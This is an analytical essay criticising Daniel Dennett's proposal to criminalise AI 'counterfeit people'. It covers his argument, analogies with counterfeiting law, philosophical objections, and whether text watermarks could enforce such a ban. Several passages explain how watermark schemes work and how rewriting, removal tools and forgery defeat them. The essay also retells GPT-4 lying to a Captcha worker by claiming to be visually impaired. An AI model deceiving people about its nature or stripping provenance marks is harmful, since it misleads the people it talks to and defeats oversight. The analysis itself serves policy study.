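# Criticism of Daniel Dennett's proposal to outlaw "counterfeit people"

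## What did Dennett ask the law to do?

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher at Tufts University who wrote mostly about consciousness and evolution. On 16 May 2023 he published a short essay in The Atlantic, *The Problem With Counterfeit People*. He asked governments to treat making such "people" as a grave crime, like counterfeiting money. By "counterfeit people" he meant AI systems that can pass for real human beings in conversation or online, and he gave no stricter definition. Critics have since objected to the vagueness of the crime, the comparison with money, the technology meant to enforce the ban, and the ban's effect on free speech.

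### The harm

The essay begins with counterfeit money, which Dennett argued has always been considered a very serious crime because it erodes the trust on which a society depends. He had already compared counterfeit people to counterfeit money in a New York magazine feature on the linguist Emily Bender. In a passage from that feature, which *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) quotes with approval, he called counterfeit money "vandalism against society", recalled that punishments once included drawing and quartering, and judged counterfeit people "at least as serious".

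Dennett predicted harm in stages, beginning with a loss of trust between individuals. Even if people learn to expose the fakes, he wrote, "the cost of such deepfakes to human trust will be enormous", since friends and relatives would have to test one another with trick questions whenever they talked online. *Unsettled Law* (2024), a paper on AI and legal liability, restates the worry, arguing that if any doctor, teacher or relative on the line might be a con artist's chatbot, the doubt alone slows society down, "even if there is no single, concrete harm".

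Dennett then turned from trust to politics. "Democracy depends on the informed (not misinformed) consent of the governed", he wrote, and counterfeit people would corrupt that consent by distracting people and playing on their fears. They would persuade voters to support policies that made voters even easier to manipulate, or people would stop paying attention and become "passive and ignorant pawns". Eventually, he argued, people would lose their freedom.

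These stages are not equally well supported. The first requires only convincing fakes and ordinary suspicion, while the later ones require someone or something to subjugate people. In a single sentence, Dennett went from powerful people, corporations and governments using the systems to control everyone's attention to the systems themselves controlling everyone. His essay described how that last step might happen but offered no evidence for it.

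### The mechanism

Part of that account rests on Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. A person playing against a chess program does this without thinking. It is far easier to assume that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen than to work through its code. A commenter on *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous that reproduced long extracts from the essay, wrote that the stance is very useful with humans, hardly useful with thermostats, and a bit useful with chatbots, though with ChatGPT it "gives out pretty quickly". Dennett did not equate being predictable in this way with being a person.

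It alarmed Dennett that people so easily take the stance towards anything that seems to talk sensibly, an inclination he called "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". He had some first-hand experience of this from an experiment reported in *Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on his works. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without picking the best. Experts on Dennett's work could tell his answers from the model's more often than chance, but much less often than the researchers had expected. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants were close to guessing.

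The experiment bears on only part of Dennett's claim because it measured only whether people could tell the sources apart when reading short written answers. It did not test the harder question for any law that relies on labels, which is whether someone who knows that a machine is talking can stop treating it as a person.

Dennett also warned that counterfeit people could multiply: "Unlike nuclear bombs, these weapons can reproduce." He explained this more fully that October in a Tufts Now interview, *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023). He argued that software can evolve because it copies itself with high fidelity and mutates very fast, and that this evolution can get out of hand. He took from Darwin the idea that the key to domestication is control of reproduction. Rats, bedbugs and pigeons have evolved to live well among humans, but they aren't domesticated because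 nobody controls their breeding. Dennett thought that similar software, which thrives on human attention without serving human interests, had already arrived.

This half is more speculative. Evolution also needs selection, and in 2023 companies and users mostly decided which chatbots to copy. Dennett's example of pigeons partly answers this objection, since a species can flourish because of human choices that no one made for its benefit, but it doesn't show that chatbots were escaping their makers.

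### The remedy

Dennett set out the legal side in a few paragraphs and drafted no statutory language. The measures differ a good deal in kind:

1. A ban on creating counterfeit people and on "passing along" those that others have made, with extremely severe penalties for both.
2. Mandatory watermarks. A watermark is a hidden pattern in text, image, sound or video that software can detect as a sign of AI origin. Dennett's model was the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on many banknotes that makes copiers and scanners refuse to copy them.
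3. Detection software in phones, computers and digital televisions, which would "interrupt any fake messages with a warning". Device makers would have to install it.
4. "Horrific penalties" for anyone who disables a watermark, or who passes along material after someone has stripped the mark out.
5. Liability of AI companies for any misuse of their products "and of the products of their products", a phrase that follows from his view that the software can evolve. He expected the companies' insurers to press them into making their systems easy to recognise.
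6. Strict liability, meaning legal responsibility that does not depend on proof of intent or carelessness. Dennett opposed the death penalty, but he wanted senior executives and their technicians to face the risk of life in prison, on top of billions in restitution.

He did not claim that this would work perfectly. He wrote that the banknote system is "not foolproof", but it is so difficult and costly to beat that almost nobody finds the effort worthwhile. The AI version would depend on device makers cooperating. Even then, the measures might only postpone the danger, and he allowed that it "may well be too late already". He hoped to make counterfeit people no more of a nuisance than counterfeit banknotes, which still exist but are rare enough that most people do not inspect their change.

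### Two readings of the ban

The first item on the list is hard to reconcile with the second, because if making a human-seeming AI is a crime, there should be nothing left to watermark. Readers have resolved this conflict in opposite ways.

Under the broad ban, making or passing along a human-seeming AI is a crime even if it carries a label. Two passages support this reading. Dennett opens the essay by writing that "we must outlaw both the creation of counterfeit people" and passing them along, and he warns flatly that "creating counterfeit digital people risks destroying our civilization". The legal philosopher John Danaher read the essay this way. In *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, he describes Dennett as calling for a "total ban", backed by the harshest punishments that morality permits.

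Under the narrow ban, it would be a crime to let an AI pass as human, either by leaving it unmarked or by removing its mark. This reading is based on the details of Dennett's remedy, which included patterns that would "scream FAKE!", warnings on devices, and penalties for people who disable watermarks. Dennett also endorsed the historian Yuval Noah Harari's demand that the law require AI to disclose that it is AI. *Unsettled Law* reads Dennett this way. It says the danger he saw was AI imitating humans without revealing what it is, and asks whether the law should require every AI, under threat of severe penalties, to announce itself conspicuously and repeat the reminder at intervals.

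The text is consistent if a labelled AI does not count as a counterfeit, just as a banknote stamped "specimen" does not. The ban on "creation" then covers only unlabelled systems. This is probably the more charitable interpretation, and it makes better sense of the measures Dennett proposed, but it fits his arguments less well. A reliable label solves the problem if people no longer know whom they are talking to. It may do little if people cannot help treating a fluent machine as a person, because they will still confide in it and believe it. If the problem is uncontrolled reproduction, a label does nothing directly to stop the copying. Dennett's fears about manipulation and evolution therefore point toward a ban that includes labelled systems, although most of his remedy fits the narrower ban.

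Which criticisms apply depends on whether the ban is broad or narrow. A defence of openly labelled tutors or companions is an objection only to the broad ban. The narrow ban is more vulnerable to evidence that users can remove watermarks, because it depends on them.

### What counterfeiting law requires

Dennett's two offences, creating counterfeit people and passing them along, resemble the two central offences in American law on counterfeit money, which is set out in the federal criminal code (*Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, published by govinfo). Section 471 makes it a crime to make, forge or alter any "obligation or other security of the United States", a category that includes banknotes. Section 472 covers passing or selling fakes, trying to pass or sell them, importing them, or keeping them. Section 473 covers dealing in fakes by buying, selling, exchanging or delivering them.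 Each offence carries a fine, up to 20 years in prison, or both.

All three sections require a prosecutor to prove intent. Under sections 471 and 472 it is "intent to defraud", and under section 473 it is intent that someone pass or use the fake "as true and genuine". A shopkeeper who unknowingly gives a counterfeit twenty in change therefore commits no offence under section 472.

Dennett's strict liability would drop this element, which would be a large departure from criminal law in general, not only from the law of money. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch name the requirement of a guilty mind among the basic principles of criminal law, although strict criminal liability does exist and they draw on it as an analogy. Strict liability is more common in civil law, where the maker of a defective product may owe damages without having been careless. Dennett did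 not say whether he meant the criminal or the civil kind. He mentioned strict liability just after life imprisonment and restitution, so he may have meant it for the prison sentences, the payments, or both. He aimed it at executives and technicians, and did not say whether it would also apply to a person who forwards a video without knowing that an AI made it.

One of the money laws, Section 474, is a better precedent for Dennett's idea than the offences his wording echoes. It deals mainly with the tools of counterfeiting, but some of its clauses do not mention a fraudulent purpose. One forbids making a plate in the likeness of an official printing plate, and another forbids making or selling a print or photograph in the likeness of the currency without official permission. This is not clearly strict liability, because American courts often read some requirement of knowledge into a criminal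 statute that is silent about intent. The section also contains a safeguard that Dennett did not mention, which directs the Treasury to make sure that its rules on electronic images do not unduly restrict legitimate use by businesses, hobbyists and the press.

### Where the idea came from

Dennett had made the criminal proposal about six years before it appeared in The Atlantic. In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, in passages that Jack Maden quotes in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* (2024), he complained of "cute, ever-more-human voices" and proposed that the makers of systems that deliberately conceal their gaps in competence "should go to jail". He called the offence "creating or using an artificial intelligence that impersonates a human being". These passages already support both readings of the later ban, since a few lines earlier he had asked only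 that people dealing with a computer should know it. The 2017 proposal differs from the later ban in the word "deliberately", which made the crime a kind of fraud that required intent.

Two years later, Dennett took a milder position in "What Can We Do?", an essay in the anthology *Possible Minds* (2019). Wired ran an adaptation under the title *Will AI Achieve Consciousness? Wrong Question* (2019). He argued that AI developers are making "tools, not colleagues", and that the law should help keep the difference visible. He called humanlike touches "false advertising" and said that anyone who encouraged people to trust a system more than it deserved should be held morally and legally responsible.

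Dennett's remedy in 2019 looked more like professional regulation than a law against counterfeiting. He wanted to license and bond the operators of powerful AI systems, as the law licenses pharmacists and crane operators. (A bonded operator has a guarantor who pays if things go wrong.) Insurers would then push the makers to search for weaknesses and disclose them. To earn a licence, an operator would have to pass a reversed Turing test. In Alan Turing's original, a machine tries to convince a judge that it is human. Dennett's version tests the judge, here the operator, who gets no licence until he or she can find the gaps in the system. Makers would publish long lists of the questions their products could not responsibly answer, like the lists of side effects in drug advertisements, and would face heavy penalties for "overlooking" flaws.

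That scheme suited the danger he then saw, misplaced trust in a machine's competence. His main example was Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and he remarked that it was "not good company". He already worried about forged recordings that were nearly undetectable, and he observed that a reputation for credibility is much easier to destroy than to protect. But machines that could converse convincingly were still some way off, and he wanted to regulate trained specialists.

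Dennett told Tufts Now that large language models were "largely unanticipated, certainly by me". By 2023 any member of the public could operate a fluent chatbot, so licensing operators made little sense. The threat had also changed, from people trusting machines too much to people no longer being able to trust one another. Dennett had come to think of the software as something that spreads. As evidence that it could escape its makers' control, he retold a story about GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that spring, which had got a human to solve a Captcha by claiming to be visually impaired. In his version, the model had apparently worked out that it was being tested and escaped onto the web. OpenAI said outside evaluators were testing the model on such tasks, and reported no escape. But the model did lie to the human worker, which was the part relevant to Dennett's concern about machines that pass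 for people.

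## What counts as a counterfeit person, and does the comparison with money hold?

### The missing definition

Crispin Sartwell, then a philosophy professor, mocked Dennett's essay on Twitter in May 2023. He explains in *I Am the Most Dangerous Artifact in Human History* (Splice Today, 2024) that he was trying to goad Dennett into defining his terms. He asked whether the ban would cover Siri, his Roomba, characters in video games, search algorithms or his cat. He joked that the novelist Martin Amis was relieved to have died before anyone could prosecute him for creating counterfeit persons. His serious complaint was that Dennett wanted life sentences for an offence that nobody could identify from Dennett's description.

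Dennett replied by email on 26 May, accusing Sartwell of misrepresenting his view to get attention and advising him to stop. Sartwell posted the email, and on 1 June Dennett wrote again to reproach him for publishing a private letter. In the emails as Sartwell quotes them, Dennett didn't explain what Sartwell had got wrong or what a counterfeit person is. He came closest to a concession when he wrote, "I always try hard to make myself understood; sometimes I fail." He also speculated more than once that Sartwell was a chatbot.

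Most of Sartwell's examples are easy to answer. Dennett was writing about artificial people who "can pass for real", and a Roomba can't pass for a person. Amis's characters cannot reply to a reader, and hardly anybody who talks to Siri thinks it is human. But "can pass" doesn't specify who has to be fooled, how often, or for how long, and a criminal statute would have to.

In a 2025 experiment reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then pick the human. When the prompt told GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to play an introverted young person who used slang, participants picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Without that persona, they picked it 36 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time. If a counterfeit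 person is whatever people usually mistake for a human, GPT-4.5 was one only when it was given the persona. The counterfeiter would then be whoever wrote the prompt, whereas Dennett wants to punish the companies' executives and technicians. Under a looser definition that includes any program that fools some people, ELIZA would also count.

Dennett returned to the offence in Into the Impossible's *Dan Dennett* (2024), a podcast interview recorded a few weeks before he died. He said it would be "particularly against the law" to introduce a counterfeit person without a watermark. This wording implies that a system with a watermark is still a counterfeit person, and "particularly" leaves it unclear whether making one would be legal. He considered the unmarked kind worse because nobody leaves out the mark by accident, so its absence would show that the maker had "nefarious reasons". This brings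 back the question of intent, which his essay had set aside by proposing strict liability.

### Would a perfect imitation still be a fake?

Other critics, familiar with Dennett's philosophy, argued that his proposal conflicts with it. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well, and that there is no further fact about whether it "really" has them. The philosopher Tim Sommers argued that a machine that fools everyone would therefore have the mind it appears to have, which leaves Dennett no grounds for calling it fake.

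*The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people*, a 2023 blog post by Noetic Engines, frames the objection in terms of philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like conscious humans but have no consciousness. Dennett had argued for decades that the idea makes no sense, because anything indistinguishable from a conscious human would be conscious. But a counterfeit person sounds a lot like a zombie, and the post asks whether Dennett "blinked" when he met one made of silicon.

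Dennett replied to Sommers that language models lack higher-order desires and so are not persons. The reply draws on a much older paper. Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), discussed six conditions that a person must meet:

1. It is rational.
2. Others can ascribe beliefs, desires and similar states to it.
3. Others take a certain stance towards it.
4. It can return that stance, by having beliefs and desires about the beliefs and desires of others.
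5. It can communicate in words. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, Dennett took this to require a further layer of intention, because a speaker intends the listener to recognise what the speaker is trying to do.
6. It is conscious of itself in a special way. Here Dennett followed Harry Frankfurt, who thought that a person can want to have different wants, as a smoker may wish to stop craving cigarettes.

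The first three conditions define only an intentional system. That class is so broad that Dennett included a potted ivy, because we can predict where it will grow by supposing that it "seeks" the light. So even if the intentional stance works perfectly on a chatbot, it has met only half the conditions.

David Wallace defended Dennett along similar lines in the comments at Daily Nous. He argued that the intentional stance might work about equally well on two systems even if only one were conscious. Dennett's theory of consciousness depends on what happens in subsystems of the brain, which a description of the whole creature's beliefs and desires leaves out. Wallace added that the two systems could not behave identically in every detail. This also answers the zombie version, because a chatbot matches a human only in conversation, whereas a zombie would match one in everything observable. Noetic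 Engines takes the view, formed after correspondence with Dennett, that he left room for conscious beings that are not persons.

But Dennett's reply to Sommers is weaker than it looks. In 1976 he treated deception as the best evidence of higher-order states. If a creature gets others to act on a false belief, and conditioning cannot explain its success, we have to credit it with intentions about what they believe. GPT-4's lie to the Captcha worker, a story Dennett liked to tell, seems to meet this test. The model may still lack the kind of desire Frankfurt described, a desire about its own desires. But David C. Wilson points out that consistency required Dennett to ascribe higher-order states by the same pragmatic test as simple beliefs, and that he explicitly did so. Dennett's reply is therefore a claim about how the models of 2023 behaved, and later models could make it false.

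Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions, rejects the charge of inconsistency for three reasons. The first is that the intentional stance works on current AI in some contexts but not in others, and the second is that being an intentional system does not make something a person. The first reason is the weakest of the three. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay in Dennett's memory, argues that researchers who experiment on language models already describe them in terms of mental states, and that the stance is the best available way to explain what the models do.

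His third reason is decisive because it applies even if artificial people are equivalent to human beings in every important respect. Powerful actors could still create large numbers of them to manipulate everyone else. Someone with a mind can still be an impostor, like a con man who phones a grandmother and claims to be her grandson.

Dennett has the stronger argument in this exchange, and Sommers largely conceded the point. Dennett evidently saw no conflict between the two ideas either. He discussed both on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk on 4 June 2023 (MLST's *Prof. Daniel Dennett* (2023)) and ended by stressing the need for legal and technological barriers.

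Still, the paper that clears Dennett of inconsistency makes the crime harder to define. It concludes that personhood is an ideal which humans only approximate and that any "passing grade" would be arbitrary, and it holds that persons need not be human. A court could not use that concept to separate real people from counterfeits. His 2017 book avoids this difficulty by referring to an AI that "impersonates a human being", because a court can establish whether the speaker was human without a theory of persons. That wording doesn't settle how convincing the impersonation has to be.

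### Kings, mints and banknotes

The political philosopher Eric Schliesser, who knew Dennett and commented on a draft of the essay, doubts its history of money in *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), a post on the blog Crooked Timber. He thinks it is far from obvious that counterfeit money did society much harm. It harmed the sovereign, who needed to control the currency because he paid salaries and collected taxes in it. Schliesser adds that in many periods fake coins helped trade when gold and silver were scarce. On his account, states abolished the death penalty for counterfeiting in the early nineteenth century, as sovereignty passed to parliaments and peoples, and later reduced the penalties further. He suspects that people had come to see successful forgeries as meeting a social need.

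English history supports the first part of this. The Treason Act of 1351 classed counterfeiting the king's coin as treason, alongside plotting the king's death. The second part fits that history badly. Parliament was more powerful than the Crown from 1689, yet it kept the death penalty for coining until 1832. It also made forging Bank of England notes a capital crime, although the Bank was a private company. More than 300 people were hanged for forging or passing those notes between 1797 and 1821. The historian Carl Wennerlind, in *The Death Penalty as Monetary Policy* (2004), connects such executions with the need to maintain public trust in the currency, which is close to Dennett's explanation. Dennett was probably wrong that trust had been the reason "from the outset", but it became an important one well before the penalties were reduced.

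In the first comment under Schliesser's post, Tim Worstall distinguished two kinds of counterfeiting, both of which rulers punished harshly. One is making coins from cheaper metal, which destroys confidence in the money. The other is making coins from the proper metal outside the royal mint. Nobody who accepts such a coin loses by it, but the king loses seigniorage, the cut he took for running the mint. Worstall wondered whether we should likewise distinguish an AI that fakes being human from one "made by not the right people".

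Dennett's argument depends only on the first crime. The second has no obvious counterpart, because nobody holds a licence to create human beings. Worstall's suggestion still raises a fair concern that companies already selling AI might use such a law against competitors.

On the podcast *Into the Impossible*, Dennett defended the comparison by repeating that counterfeiting money is no longer worth the trouble. That claim is about how the law works now, so it can be true whatever medieval kings intended.

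The comparison works better for some of Dennett's fears than for others. An undetected forged note circulates as money and does little harm to the people who handle it, but an undetected counterfeit person can go on manipulating people, which is the outcome Dennett feared most. In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher points out that Dennett worries about trust when he discusses money but moves on to freedom when he discusses people. Danaher therefore reconstructs the argument without money: anything that risks destroying democracy or freedom should be illegal, counterfeit people carry that risk, and so they should be illegal. In this version, the case for a ban can stand even if the comparison with money fails, but Dennett has to show that the risk is real.

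### A guess about motive

Danaher also uses Worstall's distinction, suggesting that if kings punished counterfeiters to protect their own power, a similar motive may explain the alarm about counterfeit people. He cites three studies of different kinds of work in which generative AI helped less skilled workers most, and a couple of studies that found little benefit for the highly skilled. AI may therefore erode the advantage of what he calls the "cognitive elite", people with advanced degrees, himself included, who have prospered in the information economy. He suggests that talk of fake persons could be a distraction from that loss.

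Danaher calls this speculation, and it isn't a very convincing account of Dennett, who had retired in 2022 and told Tufts Now that the threat to jobs was not the most pressing problem. Nor can a guess about motive refute the argument, since counterfeit people could endanger democracy whether or not Dennett was worried about his status. Danaher accepts this, writing that his suggestion does not cast doubt on Dennett's other fears. He also concedes that the early productivity findings may not last, and that the owners of AI companies may gain far more than low-skilled workers do.

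### Is the harm new, and how large is it?

In a general answer to his critics, Dennett told Tufts Now in October 2023, "If you can show that I'm wrong, I will be so grateful to you", and added that he saw no flaws in his argument.

Sommers thought that the harms were older than AI and that faking people on a mass scale would cost too much. Commenters under Schliesser's post had a similar dispute. Alex SL thought AI would make fraud only "slightly more efficient". Kevin imagined someone telling an AI to find every grandmother with a grandchild in college, learn about them both, and phone the grandmother to ask for $100 for textbooks. The grandmothers would lose their money, and afterwards no grandmother would trust a phone call. A reader in Tokyo replied that criminals in Japan had run this scam for years without AI. Alex SL doubted that swindlers would pay for such elaborate targeting, and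 expected them to save it for a few valuable victims.

Some well-known cases fit that prediction. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. In 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that an impostor had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to several foreign ministers.

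The argument from cost is much weaker now, though. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (words or parts of words). At 7 cents, generating the words for a million ten-minute phone calls would cost a few hundred dollars. A swindler would also have to pay for the voice, the phone lines and the research on each family, but generating the words is no longer the main expense.

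The quality of the imitation isn't much of an obstacle either. Jones and Bergen's participants knew that one of their two partners was a machine and were trying to spot it, while someone answering the phone usually isn't looking for one. Their result is limited, though, because it comes from five minutes of typing with strangers, whereas a grandmother knows her grandson's voice and can ask the caller about last Christmas.

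Sommers was right that the harms are older than AI, but the change AI brings is still important. Danaher's point about armies also applies to propaganda. Propagandists have always been able to hire people, but AI gives them more control over many more voices. Kevin's second harm also grows with the number of scams, since a rare scam gives people little reason to distrust every call. The evidence shows costly frauds and a much cheaper way to commit them, but not the collapse of civilisation that Dennett predicted.

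Schliesser expects something short of a collapse, because digital environments are only part of our civilisation and many things, from weddings to votes in a legislature, still require people to turn up. One commenter said that a fake participant in an online argument cannot appear at the school board meeting, but another pointed out that school boards had moved to Zoom during the pandemic.

Schliesser's other reason concerns democracy. Dennett wrote that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and Schliesser thinks this confuses an ideal with the way large societies work. He argues that voters have never known enough to meet that standard, and that parties, the press, interest groups, academics and civil servants make up for much of what they don't know. He adds that powerful people were already controlling public attention a century ago. Alex SL objected that nobody demands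 omniscience, and that democracy still needs some minimum of informed consent.

Schliesser is probably right about voters, but the institutions he relies on need to know whom they are hearing from. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, invited public comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had submitted with automated software. Dennett's worry therefore holds without the premise about informed consent, because officials cannot respond to what citizens want if they cannot tell citizens from software. But the episode also supports Sommers, because the student did this years before ChatGPT existed.

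## Could watermarks and device checks enforce the ban?

The narrow ban requires machines that can detect counterfeit people when humans can't. Dennett's model was the EURion constellation, a pattern of rings printed on banknotes. Whether a similar system could work against counterfeit people depends on why the rings work on banknotes.

### Why copiers refuse banknotes

Central banks repeat the constellation's five small rings across a banknote at different angles. Designers often hide the rings in the artwork, and on one £20 note they were the heads of musical notes. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn found the pattern in 2002, when a Xerox colour copier would not copy a 10-euro note. Photoshop and some other image editors also reject banknotes, but they detect a different hidden mark. A group of central banks supplied the software for this without revealing how it works.

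The system depends on three conditions. Few institutions issue banknotes, so they can agree on a mark. A banknote has a fixed design that a forger has to match. The makers of copiers, scanners and editing software cooperate, so the check is already built into the equipment a forger buys in any country.

AI output only partly meets the first condition. A handful of companies run the most popular chatbots, but anyone can download, run and alter open-weight models. It fails the second condition because a swindler can completely reword a message without making it less effective. Makers of phones and televisions could meet the third, but their devices would check a message only when it arrived, whereas a copier stops a forger from making the copy.

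A more damaging difference for Dennett's comparison is that central banks put the rings on genuine money, while an AI watermark goes on the fake. Removing the watermark therefore improves the fake, whereas a forger who leaves out the rings has a slightly worse copy.

### Hiding a mark in word choices

A language model writes one token at a time, and at most steps several choices would do equally well. Text watermarks work by influencing those choices. *BiMark* (2025) describes the simplest scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. In the version it describes, a secret key and the last few words determine which half of the vocabulary is favoured. The program makes the model more likely to choose words from that half, which changes as the text goes on. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can work out which words were favoured at each step and count how many the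 text contains.

A person who doesn't know the lists will pick favoured words about half the time. The detector therefore measures how many standard deviations the count of favoured words is above half the total. For a text of T words with G favoured ones, the score is z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4). A text with 140 favoured words out of 200 scores (140 − 100) / √50, or about 5.7.

| Text | Favoured words | Expected by chance | z | Chance of at least that many in unmarked text |
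|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, untouched | 140 | 100 | 5.7 | about 1 in 100 million |
| 20 words, untouched | 14 | 10 | 1.8 | about 1 in 17 |
| 200 words, after rewriting | 110 | 100 | 1.4 | about 1 in 11 |

The first two texts have the same share of favoured words, 70 percent, but only the longer one gives strong evidence. Detectors need a strict threshold, because a threshold of 1.8 would wrongly flag a great many human writers. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) used a threshold of 4 in its tests of such schemes. A 20-word message would need at least 19 favoured words to reach it.

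The scheme also requires the model to have more than one suitable word to choose from. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work. After "Principia", the only right word is "Mathematica", so the watermark cannot affect the choice. The same limit affects outsiders checking a company's claim that it marks its text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) examines an audit in which the tester repeatedly asks a model to pick a word from a set. The audit is reliable only if the model's choice is uncertain.

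Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. It picks each word through a tournament rather than pushing the model towards half the vocabulary. In a small version, the program draws eight candidates according to the model's usual probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. The key and the previous four tokens determine whether each candidate scores 0 or 1. The candidates compete in pairs, with ties broken at random, and the winners go through two more rounds with fresh scores. The last one left becomes the next word. The researchers generally used 30 rounds. Their detector checks whether the words in a text have unusually high scores.

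On average, each word still comes up as often as it would without the watermark. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows pi can recognise the game afterwards. Dathathri and colleagues tested the effect on quality with about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot, and found no significant difference in how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They also note that the next word tends to be more predictable in larger and more advanced models, which leaves less room for a watermark. Progress in AI could therefore make text watermarks weaker.

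### The rollout since August 2026

Google was already marking Gemini's text in 2024. Other companies followed when EU rules on marking AI output took effect in August 2026. Anthropic now watermarks Claude's text worldwide, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists many models released before the rules applied. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, 82 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the part of the EU's voluntary code that covers marking. But companies that signed may not mark their chatbots' text yet. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that OpenAI was then focusing mainly on images and audio.

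Companies also attach provenance metadata, a signed record of how a file was made, to images and other files. The main standard is C2PA, which camera makers also use. The record can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or saves the file in another format. Text loses it even more easily, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards points out in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026), because copying a paragraph into an email leaves the metadata behind. Text therefore needs a mark in the words themselves.

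Anthropic acknowledges that heavy rewriting can remove its watermark and that short passages contain too little evidence to detect it. The watermark can also end up on text that a human wrote. If Claude only fixes the punctuation, there may be too few changes to detect, but a heavier edit can leave a mark. A translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. A phone built to Dennett's specification would therefore "scream FAKE!" at a letter that an immigrant wrote in her own language and had Claude translate for her landlord. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog on academic publishing, expects such cases to become more common because there are many gradations between purely human and purely machine work.

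The EU code also exempts texts under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting and is cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Responding to critics who feared that watermarks would spoil AI writing, she said that quality suffers only in very short texts. The exemption is sensible given the arithmetic above, but it would also cover a text message asking a grandmother for $100.

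Less than two weeks after Anthropic explained its method, Edwards wrote about a tool that removes the mark, according to its developer, Guillaume Meyer. Meyer said he wasn't trying to help fraudsters. He objected to the way Claude marks text, and Reddit users had similar complaints, fearing that their own work would be mistaken for a machine's.

### How often detection fails

Detection can work very well on text that nobody has altered. In *SAMark* (2026), a detector for SynthID caught 99.2 percent of marked texts in one test while wrongly flagging 1 percent of unmarked ones. Tamim and Khan's detectors did much worse, missing between 70 and 83 percent of unaltered marked texts, depending on the scheme. But they used only 30 texts per scheme and an open-source version of SynthID rather than Google's own system, so their results probably reflect their set-up more than they reflect Gemini or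 Claude.

The studies agree much more about rewriting. When Tamim and Khan tested rewriting that kept the meaning, their detectors missed every text they had previously caught for two schemes and 58 out of 59 for SynthID. They also cite WaterPark, a larger 2025 benchmark in which moderate rewriting cut SynthID's detection rate from 99.8 to 49.8 percent. In one of *SAMark*'s comparisons, the rate started at only 23.8 percent and fell to 10.4 percent when the rewriting got stronger. *VOW* (2026) tested several schemes against rewriting by GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, and none remained reliably detectable.

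Better designs may change this. *SAMark* puts its mark in the meaning of a passage, and its detection rate barely changed in the comparison where SynthID's fell. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports a detector that still ranked a marked text above an unmarked one about 91 percent of the time after eight rounds of rewriting, by which point the text had badly deteriorated. But a phone would have to judge a single text with few false alarms, which is harder than ranking two texts correctly.

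False alarms would matter on a phone. Tamim and Khan's SynthID detector wrongly flagged 10 of 184 human-written texts that a model had paraphrased, or 5.4 percent, while the other two detectors flagged none. At that rate, someone whose phone checked 50 messages a day would get nearly three false warnings daily. Even a 1 percent rate would produce one every other day, and most people would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

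Someone can also cause a false alarm on purpose. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* describes ETH Zurich research in which attackers forged a watermark on human-written text more than 80 percent of the time, for less than $50. The experiments tested earlier schemes, so they don't show that Claude's mark is as easy to forge. But forgery would be especially harmful under Dennett's plan, because an opponent could make a politician's genuine statement set off the warning.

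### Is a deterrent enough?

Dennett wanted to deter counterfeiting, not prevent every case, and imperfect watermarks might deter most people. Edwards expects the marks to remain in ordinary use, because people who are neither technical nor criminal seldom bother with dubious apps. A company that fills a website with unlabelled chatbot articles, or a student who hands one in, may well leave the mark in place.

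Professional fraudsters could remove the watermarks, which costs almost nothing in published tests. Removal may change the wording, but a swindler doesn't care as long as the story stays the same. A forger who defeats the protection on a banknote still has to print and pass every note, whereas one developer's removal tool works for everyone who downloads it. Watermarks could therefore hinder careless fakes while doing little about the deliberate fraud that worried Dennett more.

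Dennett's "horrific penalties" for disabling a watermark would have to deter people where the technology can't stop them, but the penalties are hard to apply because ordinary editing also removes watermarks. Anthropic says a complete rewrite will remove one, and adds that it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. The law would have to consider intent, which Dennett wanted to drop, to distinguish a swindler from a journalist who puts a chatbot's summary into her own words.

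### Fakes that never carry a mark

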